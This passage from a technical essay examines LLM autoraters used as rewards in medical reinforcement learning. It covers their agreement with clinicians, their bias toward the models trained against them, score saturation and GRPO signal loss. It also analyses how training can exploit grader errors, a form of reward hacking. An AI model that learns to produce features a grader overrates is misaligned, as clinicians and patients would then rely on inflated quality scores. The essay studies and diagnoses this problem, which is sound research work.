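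This is a harder test because the two raters read different conversations about the same case. Much of the loss appears even when the autorater rates both sets of conversations. Its scores for simulated and human conversations correlated at 0.68 for the base model and 0.43 for the trained model, but at only 0.14 for deltas. The trained model's interviews were much shorter with the simulated patient, and its scores varied more than the base model's from one simulated conversation to the next. The interface differed too, so the simulated patient isn't necessarily the cause.

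Yet training on this reward produced a model that psychiatrists rated higher. The reward may have been useful despite being a poor guide to individual cases because GRPO uses it to rank several attempts at the same case, not to identify the cases in which the trained model beats the base model. If the ranking is right somewhat more often than wrong, the random errors tend to cancel over thousands of cases, though any bias would remain.

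None of the correlations above measures that ranking directly. Deltas come closest, but they compare two models, whereas GRPO compares attempts by one model. A direct test would have psychiatrists rank several of the trained model's conversations with the same patient, but the human part of this study had only one conversation per model and case.

### The two-group test in ResidencyRL

Liévin and colleagues report a simpler check in an appendix to the ResidencyRL paper, using cases in which physicians had compared the two models side by side. The autorater's median delta was +0.61 where physicians preferred the trained model and +0.31 where they did not, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

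They describe this as a correlation between the autorater and the physicians, but the test compares two groups. It shows that larger deltas tend to occur where physicians preferred the trained model. It doesn't measure how closely the size of a delta follows the strength of a physician's preference, and it can't be compared with the ρ of 0.40 from the psychiatric study.

The second group also has only 12 cases, compared with 85 in the first, so a few different verdicts could noticeably change its median. The two medians also don't show how much the groups overlap. If many of the 85 cases had deltas below +0.31, a small delta would be a poor warning that physicians might disagree.

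Still, the direction matches that of the psychiatric study. The autorater's deltas were larger where clinicians also saw an improvement. The autorater also favoured the trained model in at least half of the 12 cases in which physicians didn't, since its median delta for those cases was positive.

### An autorater built only for evaluation

Agreement can look much better when nobody has trained a model against the autorater, though this may be due to how researchers measured agreement. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, built an autorater to check whether treatment and diagnostic plans follow BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. It runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash and places each plan in one of four tiers, from "adherent" to "major deviation". Major deviations include unsafe doses and missed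 life-threatening warning signs.

They compared it with physicians' ratings of 200 plans written by an AI system.

| Autorater's rating | Physician: adherent | Physician: minor deviation | Physician: moderate deviation | Physician: major deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent | 150 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Minor deviation | 3 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate deviation | 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Major deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

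The autorater and the physicians gave the same rating to 178 of the 200 plans (89.0%). Rating every plan "adherent" would have matched the physicians on 79%, because they put 158 plans in that tier. Agreement expected by chance is 66.3%, which gives a kappa of 0.67, a substantial improvement on chance.

Bergamaschi and colleagues also report that the autorater's and physician's ratings were at most one tier apart for 96.0% of the plans. But an autorater that called every plan a "minor deviation" would have been within one tier of the physician for 199 of the 200 plans (99.5%).

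The errors that matter most for a reward are faulty plans that receive full marks. Physicians found some deviation in 42 plans, and the autorater rated 13 of these, nearly a third, "adherent". Overall agreement was still 89% because faulty plans were uncommon. The sample contained only one major deviation, which the autorater caught, so agreement on the most dangerous errors is close to unknown.

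Each physician saw an initial rating from an earlier version of the autorater and either confirmed or corrected it, so the physicians' ratings were not independent of the autorater. People tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, and confirming takes less effort than correcting. The researchers then adjusted the autorater's prompt to fit these 200 ratings, so the 89% measures how well the autorater fits the data used to adjust it. They say the autorater needs blinded validation on new plans, including more with severe errors.

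The difference between a kappa of 0.67 when physicians reviewed a rating already on the page and −0.14 in the psychiatric study does not show that training ruined a good autorater. Graders in the psychiatric study worked without seeing the autorater's scores, and each verdict depended on the difference between two long interviews. That study also could not have a kappa from before training, because its kappa compares the base model with the trained model.

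When the researchers ran the autorater again on the same plans, it gave the same rating 98.5% of the time, which is evidence of its reliability but not its validity.

### What agreement before training can justify

An agreement study justifies using an autorater only on outputs like those in the study. It is easy to exceed that limit even when the score isn't used for training. Bergamaschi and colleagues validated their autorater on plans written by AI, then used it to grade plans written by primary care physicians, and it rated 50.5% of the physicians' plans "adherent". They caution that physicians write short, prioritised notes while language models list as many tests as they can, and that a detailed rubric may reward the longer list. The validation included no plans written by physicians, so it can't show how much of their lower score is due to this difference in style.

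Training a model against an autorater creates a similar change in the outputs, and this change depends on the autorater's own errors. Of the 163 AI plans that the autorater rated "adherent", physicians agreed on 150, or 92%. If a developer used that rating as a reward, the model could increase its reward by writing more plans like those 150 or more like the other 13. The 92% comes from plans that one AI system wrote before any such training, so it can't be used to predict which kind the model would write more often.

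Low agreement before training is more informative than high agreement. If an autorater can't rank the base model's outputs in roughly the order clinicians would, there is little reason to expect training on its scores to help, and the developer can rewrite the rubric or choose another autorater before starting a run. If agreement is high, the developer still has to measure it again on the trained model's outputs, with clinicians who haven't seen the autorater's scores.

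Remeasuring only the correlation between autorater and clinician scores within each model isn't enough, because that correlation would stay the same if the autorater scored every transcript from the trained model half a point too high.

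## Does an autorater favour the model that was trained against it?

Liévin and colleagues report deltas that look like a constant overstatement of this kind. In the 12 ResidencyRL cases where physicians did not prefer the trained model, the autorater's median delta was still +0.31. They describe this as a positive bias, meaning the autorater overstates the trained model's advantage compared with expert judgment. They think it probably arose because training had optimised the model against similar automated scores.

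The scores were similar but not identical, because these deltas come from a separate list of criteria for each case rather than from the training rubric. For a patient with symptoms of a fungal infection, one criterion was whether the doctor asked about travel to regions where such infections occur. But a Gemini model did the grading both here and in training, so a habit that the training reward encouraged could also raise the score on new criteria.

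Liévin and colleagues also cite a mean delta of +0.63 over all 97 cases, including the 85 in which physicians preferred the trained model. Any evidence of bias has to come from the 12 disputed cases, where the mean delta was +0.31.

### How noise can look like bias

When the autorater gives a positive delta in a case where the physician saw no improvement, the error could be the autorater's or the physician's. If the trained model is better in nearly every case, and a single physician sometimes misjudges a pair, then the cases where the physician saw no improvement will include many in which the trained model was in fact better. An unbiased autorater would give those cases positive deltas.

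A simple model with assumed distributions illustrates how much noise this would take, though it is not an estimate from the study. Let T be the true gain in a case, which we can think of as the average rating from a very large number of physicians. One physician's rating X is T plus random error. Assume T and the error are normally distributed, and measure them in standard deviations of X. The reliability r is the share of the variance in X that comes from T.

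Physicians preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases. A normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 is above zero 87.6% of the time if its mean is 1.155. In the other 12.4% of cases, the average rating is

1.155 − φ(1.155) / 0.124 = 1.155 − 1.651 = −0.496

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. But a low rating is partly bad luck, so the best estimate of the true gain lies closer to the overall mean:

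E(T | X) = 1.155 + r(X − 1.155)

Putting the average rating of −0.496 into this formula gives the mean true gain in the disputed cases:

1.155 − 1.651r

If the reliability of a single physician's rating, r, is below about 0.70, even an unbiased autorater would have a positive mean delta in the cases where physicians did not prefer the trained model.

The normal model fits the physicians' ratings reasonably well. Their mean rating for overall impression was +1.21 on a scale from −2 to +2, and the width of its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.95. That puts the mean about 1.27 standard deviations above zero, rather than 1.155. Using 1.27 would raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.73.

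To estimate the autorater's bias from its scores, we assume that each delta is a constant bias plus some multiple of the true gain. We also treat the two medians (+0.61 where physicians preferred the trained model and +0.31 where they didn't) as if they were means.

| Reliability of one physician's rating | Mean true gain in the disputed cases (standard deviations) | Implied bias (points on the five-point scale) |
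|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.66 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.33 | +0.37 |

If the reliability is about 0.3, the data can be explained without bias. At 0.5, bias would account for roughly a third of the autorater's average delta, and at 0.7 about half. These figures are rough because the median for the disputed cases is based on only 12 cases.

The actual reliability is unknown because only one physician rated each case. It may also be lower than physicians' disagreements alone would suggest, because the autorater's delta for each case was an average over three simulated runs, whereas the physician compared one pair of conversations. If the trained model did badly in the conversation the physician read but well in the other runs, the physician and the autorater could disagree and both be right.

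To separate bias from noise, a second physician who hasn't seen the first verdict could rate the disputed pairs again. The average of the new ratings would estimate the true gain in those cases without any assumption about reliability, because the first physician's errors don't affect the second's ratings. If the new ratings mostly favour the trained model, the autorater was right. If they don't, and the autorater still gives those conversations positive deltas, it is biased. Twelve cases are too few for a firm answer, so researchers would need several physicians per case or a larger set of cases.

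### Larger gains under the training autorater

The psychiatric study offers stronger evidence because Schmidgall and colleagues measured the gain from training in several ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the training reward and the main evaluation scores. Schmidgall and colleagues call the training and evaluation instances "functionally independent", but instances of the same model probably make similar errors.

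On the same 120 transcripts, the standardised effect of training was 1.48 under the autorater and 0.71 under the psychiatrists. The measure is d_z:

d_z = mean of the deltas / standard deviation of the deltas

The autorater's effect size (d_z) is about twice as large, and the two confidence intervals (1.21 to 1.86 and 0.47 to 1.02) don't overlap. Its mean improvement isn't necessarily twice as large, because d_z divides each rater's mean delta by the spread of that rater's own deltas. Random error in the ratings therefore makes d_z smaller even if it leaves the mean unchanged.

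The psychiatrists' deltas probably contain a lot of random error, since a different psychiatrist graded each transcript in a pair. If the psychiatrists and the autorater measured the same gains and only the psychiatrists made random errors, the psychiatrists' d_z would equal the autorater's multiplied by the square root of the reliability of the psychiatrists' deltas. That reliability would have to be 0.23 to explain why their d_z was 0.71 when the autorater's was 1.48. This is very low, but the other results don't rule it out. It would limit the correlation between the two sets of deltas to about 0.48, and the observed correlation was 0.40.

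The two raters favoured the trained model in 55 and 46 of 60 pairs respectively. This adds little, because effect sizes of 1.48 and 0.71 already predict counts of 56 and 46 if deltas are normally distributed.

Comparing gains in points instead of standard deviations removes the problem of random error, but raters can also differ in how they use a scale. Baek, Hur and Kim (2026), in *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, had four open-source models grade AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 synthetic patients with type 2 diabetes. Some recommendations came from models that could consult reference documents, and the others from models that had only the patient's case. When the graders also received a rubric written for each patient, the gap in scores between the two kinds of recommendation grew by a factor of 1.76 to 5.10, depending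 on the question. The recommendations were the same and nobody had trained a model against the graders, so a larger gap is not in itself a sign of favouritism.

### An autorater from another developer

Schmidgall and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna score consultations with simulated patients in 127 cases. This gave them a rater from a different model family, since the trained model and the autorater used to train it both came from Google.

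| Autorater | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.294 | 0.564 | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.278 | 0.443 | 0.165 |

The trained model still had a clear advantage at every level of difficulty when GPT-5.6-Luna did the grading, so the gain isn't specific to Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the gain was 39% smaller than under Gemini. The two autoraters gave the base model almost the same score and disagreed mainly about the trained model. If GPT-5.6-Luna were simply stricter, it would probably have scored both models lower. The results are consistent with training having moved the model towards outputs that Gemini overrates.

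The scoring formula exaggerates this a little. Schmidgall and colleagues converted each reward R to a scale from 0 to 1 as follows:

score = ((R + 5) / 8)²

Squaring stretches the upper part of the scale, where the trained model's scores lie. Reversing the formula on the average scores gives a gain of about 1.67 reward points under Gemini and 1.11 under GPT-5.6-Luna, which is 34% smaller. Most of the disagreement therefore remains, though these figures are approximate because squaring an average does not give the average of the squares.

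There are other possible explanations. The score includes all-or-nothing penalties for serious failures. Inventing clinical information, for example, lowers the reward by 2 points, and the share of consultations that Gemini penalised for this fell from 46.5% to 3.1%. Two autoraters with different thresholds for such a penalty could produce quite different gains even if neither favoured a model. GPT-5.6-Luna may also be worse than Gemini at recognising good psychiatric interviewing. Schmidgall and colleagues compared only Gemini's scores with those of psychiatrists, so it isn't known which autorater's gain is closer to the truth.

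Even close agreement between the autoraters would not have settled the matter, because, as Schmidgall and colleagues point out, they may share stylistic preferences.

### Simulated patients also inflate the gain

Whether psychiatrists or the simulator played the patients made a difference of similar size. In the 60 cases that both played, Gemini 3.1 Pro measured a gain of 0.21 with psychiatrists and 0.34 with the simulator. These figures are on the clinical rubric before penalties, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.270 and 0.165 above.

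The autorater was the same in both settings, so its preferences alone don't explain the difference. Both models scored higher with simulated patients than with people, the trained model by 0.23 and the base model by only 0.10. The trained model was trained on this simulator throughout, so it may have learned what makes the simulated patient disclose information, which would help less with a person. The different interface may also have contributed.

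A developer who used only the simulator and the training autorater would have found a d_z of 2.11, about three times the psychiatrists' 0.71. Both evaluations show an improvement, but the automated one is a poor measure of its size.

### Where a bias could come from

At least four mechanisms could make an autorater overrate a trained model, and they call for different remedies.

One reason an autorater may favour the model trained against it is that training rewards responses that benefit from the autorater's errors, such as giving too much credit for a certain way of expressing sympathy, as well as responses that are actually better. This can happen even if the autorater and the model come from different developers.

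The psychiatric study's scores for communication are a good place to look for such errors. In the 127 simulated cases, the autorater's largest gain was in alliance and communication, which covers the relationship between doctor and patient and rose from 0.321 to 0.827. This category has 2/11 of the weight in the clinical score but accounts for 28% of the gain. Clinicians in the human study saw much smaller improvements. Psychiatrists who played the patients found that the trained model met 82.0% of the items on a communication checklist, compared with 65.2% for the base model. The psychiatrists who graded the transcripts rated it only 0.20 points higher out of 5 for fostering a relationship, and the difference was not statistically significant. The simulated cases and the human study used different patients, conversations and questions, so these figures can't measure the autorater's error.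 A better test would have psychiatrists and the autorater answer the same questions about the same transcripts.

A judge can overrate text from its own model even without any training against its scores, a bias called self-preference. Baek and colleagues cite earlier research that links this bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. On this account, a judge gives higher scores to text that resembles what it would have generated.

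Measuring self-preference requires separating it from general leniency. In the diabetes study, the same four models wrote and graded the recommendations. Gemma-4 gave scores about 13 points higher out of 100 than Qwen-3.5 did, but its own recommendations received only 2.4 points more than Qwen-3.5's. A high score from Gemma-4 for its own work could therefore reflect general leniency. Self-preference would appear as Gemma-4 scoring its own work above Qwen-3.5's by a larger margin than other graders do.

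In both Google studies, the base model and the trained model belong to the same family as the autorater. A fixed preference for Gemini's writing would raise both scores and largely cancel out in the difference between them. The preference would affect that difference only if training had made the model's writing more like the autorater's own. Training could do this, because an autorater that prefers familiar text would reward the model for producing it. Self-preference would then be one of the errors that training exploits.

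A related problem is preference leakage, which Li, Sun and colleagues describe in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They trained smaller models on text generated by a large model and found that judges related to the large model favoured the smaller ones. A judge counted as related if it was the same model as the generator, if one was derived from the other, or if both belonged to the same family. The smaller models inherit preferences from their training data, so a judge can favour them without having supplied a reward.

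Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the cases, including the reference diagnoses and treatment plans used for grading, although neither clinical model learned by copying its consultations. Clinicians did not individually review the 48,243 psychiatric training cases. If Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to recommend a particular treatment, that tendency could carry over into the reference plans, and the reward would then favour a model that recommends the same treatment. An autorater from another developer would have the same bias if it graded against the same references. This risk is smaller in the 127 evaluation cases, because psychiatrists reviewed and corrected them.

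The rubric's criteria may also differ from those of experts. The psychiatric rubric has items on whether doctor and patient agreed on goals and tasks. The psychiatrists who played the patients filled in a questionnaire on the same themes, originally designed for psychotherapy, and marked all of it as not applicable in 50 of 120 consultations. Many evidently thought such questions did not suit a single intake interview. A model that learns to discuss goals and tasks would still earn a higher reward from an autorater that applies the rubric correctly.

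Any autorater that followed the rubric would reproduce this bias, so replacing the autorater would not remove it. Researchers could detect it by having experts score the same transcripts twice, once with the rubric and once by their overall judgment. If the trained model's advantage is larger with the rubric, the developer should change the rubric.

The smaller gain under GPT-5.6-Luna is therefore much better evidence about errors and preferences specific to Gemini than about the reference answers and the rubric. Held-out autoraters, which take no part in training, are a useful general test but share this limitation.

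### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers have seen similar problems with automatic metrics. A translation system can generate many candidates and use a metric to choose among them, much as in best-of-n sampling. If researchers then evaluate the system with the same metric, the system's score will partly reflect the metric's errors.

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines metric interference as the use of the same or related metrics both to tune a system and to evaluate it. The paper examines metrics used to filter training data and to choose among candidate translations. In both cases, interference distorted the scores of individual translations, even when the evaluation used a different but related metric. This is also a reason to be cautious about autoraters from other model families, since models from different developers may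 have been trained on much of the same text.

Organisers of translation competitions have warned about this problem. Kocmi and colleagues based their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) on automatic metrics, and cautioned that it might favour systems that use such metrics to choose their outputs. The official ranking would come from human evaluation.

But an independent metric can also miss a real improvement. Freitag and colleagues, in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022), chose translations using BLEURT, a metric based on a neural network. Human evaluators rated the results significantly better than ordinary output, but BLEU, the independent metric in this case, rated them less favourably. BLEU is an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation. So although the smaller gain under GPT-5.6-Luna shows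 that the size of the improvement depends on the autorater, the smaller figure isn't necessarily the correct one.

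## What is lost when scores reach the top of the scale?

Scores are saturated when they are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate better outputs from worse ones. Saturation can make a real gain almost disappear, whereas positive bias makes a gain look larger than it is. ResidencyRL's clearest examples of saturation come from Liévin and colleagues' evaluation on telehealth cases designed by clinicians.

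### Autorater grades beside physicians' preferences

Gemini graded both models on 299 of these cases, using scales from 1 to 5. The physicians rated their preferences on 97 of them, from −2 (base model much better) to +2 (trained model much better).

| Dimension | Autorater's mean, base model | Autorater's mean, trained model | Physicians preferred trained model | Physicians' mean preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
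| Diagnosis | 4.98 | 5.00 | 66.0% | +0.89 |
| Overall management | 4.72 | 4.82 | 75.3% | +0.93 |
| Safety | 4.73 | 4.80 | 42.3% | +0.53 |
| Naturalness | 2.52 | 3.24 | 47.4% | +0.56 |

A mean grade depends on how much better each consultation was, while a preference rate counts the cases in which physicians preferred a model, however small the difference. If the trained model were very slightly better every time, physicians could prefer it in 100% of cases while its mean grade hardly changed. Because physicians could also have no preference, a rate below 50% can still favor the trained model. For safety, they preferred it in 42.3% of cases and the base model in only 3.1%, with no preference in the rest. The figures for naturalness are similar, with 3.1% for the base model.

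The table shows that the two methods rank the improvements differently. The autorater's grades improved most for naturalness and least for diagnosis, while the physicians' preferences were stronger for diagnosis and management than for naturalness. A developer who read only the autorater's grades would conclude that training had mainly improved the model's conversational manner.

The autorater could hardly have shown an improvement in diagnosis, because the base model's mean of 4.98 out of 5 left room for a gain of only 0.02. Each case had three runs, so even if every imperfect grade was a 4 in a different case, the base model fell short of full marks in at most about 22 of the 299 cases. Physicians preferred the trained model's diagnostic assessment in 64 of the 97 cases they reviewed. In at least 42 of those 64, the autorater could not register an improvement because the base model already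 had full marks or, in cases such as medication refills, no diagnosis grade.

Some of the physicians' preference for the trained model's diagnoses may be a halo effect. They found its information gathering more complete in 90.7% of cases, and a doctor who has just read a thorough interview may think better of the diagnosis that follows. But they called most pairs a tie on accuracy, meaning the absence of invented facts (77.3%), and on empathy and tone (62%). On empathy and tone, they preferred the trained model in 29.9% of pairs and the base model in 8.2%.

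### The loss for measurement

Saturation also makes it harder to check an autorater against experts. A correlation needs variation, and if all the outputs are about equally good, random error accounts for more of the differences between scores. The standard formula for this effect, known as range restriction, is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

where r is the original correlation between score and quality, r′ is the new one, and u is the new standard deviation of quality divided by the old one. The formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with quality and that the random error stays the same size.

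Suppose the correlation between score and quality is 0.60 before training, and training halves the standard deviation of quality by eliminating the worst outputs. At first, quality accounts for 0.36 of the variance in scores and error for 0.64. Halving the standard deviation cuts quality's contribution to a quarter, or 0.09, while error still contributes 0.64. The new correlation is √(0.09 / 0.73), or about 0.35.

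The autorater in this example makes the same errors as before, and only the outputs have changed. A lower correlation after training is therefore weak evidence that optimisation has damaged the autorater, unless the researchers also show that expert ratings vary as much as they did before.

A ceiling on scores can cause the same drop even when quality varies as much as before. Suppose an autorater's underlying judgment correlates with quality at 0.60, but it gives 90% of outputs a 5 and the rest a 4. If judgment and quality are normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality is again about 0.35. With 98% of outputs at 5, roughly as in the base model's diagnosis grades, even perfect judgment would give a correlation of only about 0.35. A developer can't tell from the correlation alone whether the outputs have become more alike or the scale's upper limit is hiding their differences.

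### The loss for training

If eight outputs for the same case all score 5, each score equals the group's mean, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

A single grading error makes this worse. Suppose all eight outputs deserve a 5 but the autorater gives one of them a 4. The mean is 4.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the advantages are

(4 − 4.875) / 0.331 = −2.65 for the output with the 4

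(5 − 4.875) / 0.331 = +0.38 for each of the others

The lowest advantage an output can have in a group of eight is −2.65. If four outputs are dangerous and score 1 while the other four are excellent and score 5, their advantages are only −1 and +1.

Even rare errors of this kind can matter. If the autorater wrongly marks down 2% of perfect outputs at random, about 15% of groups in which every output is perfect will contain at least one error, and the resulting updates will be based only on those errors. These updates do lasting harm mainly when the errors follow a pattern, such as marking down short answers.

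In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups carry no signal. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to alternate between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them, while an even smaller model graded the answers. On 100 fixed prompts, between 27% and 32% of groups had identical rewards, and so no signal, at each check up to step 800. The share was 44% at step 1,000. The average score on five outside benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. In runs with their own method, most groups without a signal had high scores, so the usual problem was a ceiling rather than uniform failure.

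A composite reward reduces the problem. ResidencyRL's reward adds up scores on 26 axes and several penalties, so eight consultations will rarely tie even if all get a 5 for diagnosis. A mistaken 4 for diagnosis lowers the reward by 0.167. If the rewards in the group otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an assumed figure), this lowers the consultation's advantage by about 0.5 instead of 2.65. A mistaken 4 on one documentation axis lowers it by about 0.03.

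When scores on an axis saturate, that axis stops influencing training, and the other axes determine what the model learns. An axis influences GRPO in proportion to its weight multiplied by how much its grades vary within a group. Liévin and colleagues report that the documentation score saturated immediately. Documentation makes up a ninth of the primary score, but it has no influence when every clinical note in a group gets the same grade. The score still offers some protection against decline, since an unusually bad note would lower the reward, but it no longer rewards better notes.

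### Three causes of saturation

Scores can reach the top because the task is solved, the rubric is too coarse, or the autorater can't detect the remaining differences.

Nothing is lost if the task is solved, because the outputs are about equally good and further training on that criterion has no purpose. This plausibly explains part of the saturation in ResidencyRL, since physicians judged many comparisons on safety and accuracy to be ties. But ties only show that two models are equal, and both could share the same fault.

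A coarse rubric gives the same grade to outputs that experts would grade differently. In the telehealth evaluation, the autorater gives a 5 for management whenever the model correctly recognises an emergency and refers the patient at once, however short the conversation. The base model's brief consultation with the man with possible signs of a stroke seems to meet the standard for a 5, yet the reviewing physician preferred the trained model's plan. The safety rubric counts an unnecessary referral to the emergency department as safe, which is reasonable but puts most cautious answers at 4 or 5.

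Liévin and colleagues also graded the same conversations against criteria written for each case. The base model averaged 3.93 on these criteria, well below its 4.98 for diagnosis. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the case-specific criteria cover much more than diagnosis. But the lower score shows that the autorater could find faults in these consultations when the rubric named specific things to look for.

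Human readers' scores can also cluster at the top of a scale. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) examines a Korean writing rubric whose scale for creative content has only two printed levels, 0 and 10. Every rating of an essay written by a language model was a 10 on this scale, and 70 of 72 ratings were a 5 on another criterion with levels of 0 and 5. In one phase of the study, 47 of the 1,440 scores fell between the printed levels, which suggests that readers sometimes saw differences those levels could not record.

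When scores reach the top of the scale, adding more points to it can make judges less consistent. *PersistBench* (2026) compared scales with 5 to 10 points, using three judge models on 30 samples. All three gave the same score to 40.0% of samples on the 5-point scale and 34.5% on the 6-point scale. Exact agreement is harder with more options, but the variation between judges also grew after adjusting for the length of the scale. With so few samples, this evidence is only suggestive. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) tested judges on a scale from 1 to 5 and on an arbitrary range from 0.74 to 1.48. More capable judges were generally better at separating correct from incorrect answers, and their scores depended less on the choice of scale.

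An autorater can cause scores to cluster at the top even when the scale has plenty of room. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used most of the scale, while two Qwen models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10. The larger Qwen model had the stronger ceiling effect, so using a larger autorater may not fix the problem.

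Some of these autoraters may be able to detect differences that their scores don't reflect. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites an essay-grading study in which Llama-3.1-8B reached a weighted kappa of 0.021 when it scored essays one at a time and 0.633 when it compared them in pairs. This is one reason Liévin and colleagues suggest pairwise tournaments to raise the ceiling.

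Chen and colleagues partly automate the search for the cause of a tie by measuring how much the tied outputs differ in wording and meaning. Their method skips groups with nearly identical outputs, but if the outputs vary, it treats the rubric as the cause and uses the group to train a better one. That diagnosis can be wrong when a task is solved, since eight correct answers can differ a great deal in wording and still deserve the same score. The method also doesn't distinguish a poor rubric from a grader that misapplies a good one.

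A developer can tell the three causes apart by asking clinicians to compare pairs of outputs that both received top scores. If the clinicians mostly see no difference in quality, the task is solved, at least as far as they can tell. If they prefer one output for a reason that no criterion mentions, the rubric is incomplete. If an existing criterion covers the reason, the autorater missed the difference.

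### Telling excellent outputs from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best outputs do most of the damage in training. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The ideal solution has a known form:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(score/β)

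Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model change more. Suppose the base model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. Training then increases the probability of an output that scores 1.0, relative to one that scores 0.5, by a factor of about 148. The top tenth of the base model's outputs grows to 63% of the trained model's outputs.

Errors in ranking the better outputs matter much more than errors in ranking the worse ones. With a perfect reward and a β of 0.1, the trained model's output beats a random output of the base model 90% of the time. If the reward ranks the worse half of outputs in exactly the wrong order, that figure barely changes. If it ranks the better half in the wrong order, the figure drops to about 60%.

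If a share c of the base model's outputs gets the top score, training on that score can't favour the better outputs among them. By the same formula, even unlimited optimisation then raises the average output only to the 1 − c/2 quantile of the base model's quality distribution. That is the 95th percentile when the top 10% of outputs tie, but only the 51st when 98% tie, which is hardly better than the average output before training.

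The theory assumes that the score depends only on quality, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. This leaves out errors such as a preference for long answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by refining rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each prompt, then compared pairs of strong answers and added criteria that separated them. In one medical example, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required an answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

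They then measured how often each rubric picked the answer that GPT-4.1 judged better, and used the rubrics to train a small model. The "good" pairs came from a weaker Gemini model, the "great" pairs from a stronger one, and the diverse pairs from a wider set of strong models. The last two columns show results on health questions.

| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on weaker answers | Win rate after training | HealthBench score |
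|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with 1 good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with 1 great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with 4 great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with 4 great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so an accuracy of 40.3% isn't worse than guessing. Refinement helped more with the stronger answers than with the weaker ones, as the theory recommends, but every rubric still failed to pick the preferred answer in more than half of the stronger pairs. Accuracy on strong answers also can't fully explain the training results, because the diverse pairs gave the best-trained model even though their rubric was slightly less accurate on those answers than the one from four great pairs.

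GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so the win rates may partly reflect its own preferences. The HealthBench scores are a more independent check because physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria.

A rubric that separates outputs well at the start of training may not do so at the end. In a script-writing task, *RARE* (2026) recorded when each initial criterion first gave full credit to all eight outputs in a group. The cumulative share of criteria that had done so rose faster late in training. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) keeps a criterion only if its verdicts vary between outputs and correlate with whether the final answer is correct. The correlation requirement rules out criteria that separate outputs for irrelevant reasons, but it requires tasks with a known answer, which most clinical conversations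 lack.

### Scores on HealthBench

HealthBench and its successor, HealthBench Professional, leave more room for scores to rise than a general 5-point scale does. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes both as realistic health conversations graded with physician-written rubrics for qualities such as accuracy, communication and appropriate escalation.

In the May 2026 results listed in *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, a system called MDIA ranked first with 62.7. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and answers written by physicians scored 43.7.

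These scores are far from the maximum, so the benchmark can still separate systems. The meaning of differences above 43.7 is less clear. GPT-5.4 graded the physicians' answers in this listing, and a detailed rubric may reward longer lists, as Bergamaschi and colleagues cautioned about their own autorater. A system that scores 60 may give better advice than the physicians did, or it may cover more rubric items. Clinicians could find out which by comparing the answers without seeing the scores.

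## Why does optimising a score weaken its link with quality?

One can write an autorater's score for an output as the output's quality plus the autorater's error:

S = Q + E

The error E is everything that moves the score S away from quality, such as undeserved credit for length. Selecting outputs by S favours positive errors as well as high quality, because either can produce a high score.

### Selection with harmless errors

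Suppose that Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of an output with score s is then

s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = s/2

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. Since the score S has a standard deviation of √2, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs averages about 3.55. Quality and error each contribute about 1.77 of this on average.

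The score therefore overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two. An autorater without errors would have selected an output of quality 2.51, so the errors also remove about 30% of the possible gain. But the winner is still much better than an average output, and under these assumptions, increasing n always improves it further.

The link between score and quality still weakens. The correlation between S and Q is 0.71 across all outputs but only about 0.39 among the winners of many such selections, because the winners' scores fall in a narrow range near the top.

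Random errors in an autorater's scores mostly average out during training. Errors that recur whenever an output has a particular feature are the main danger, because the policy can learn to produce that feature.

### Features that raise the score and lower quality

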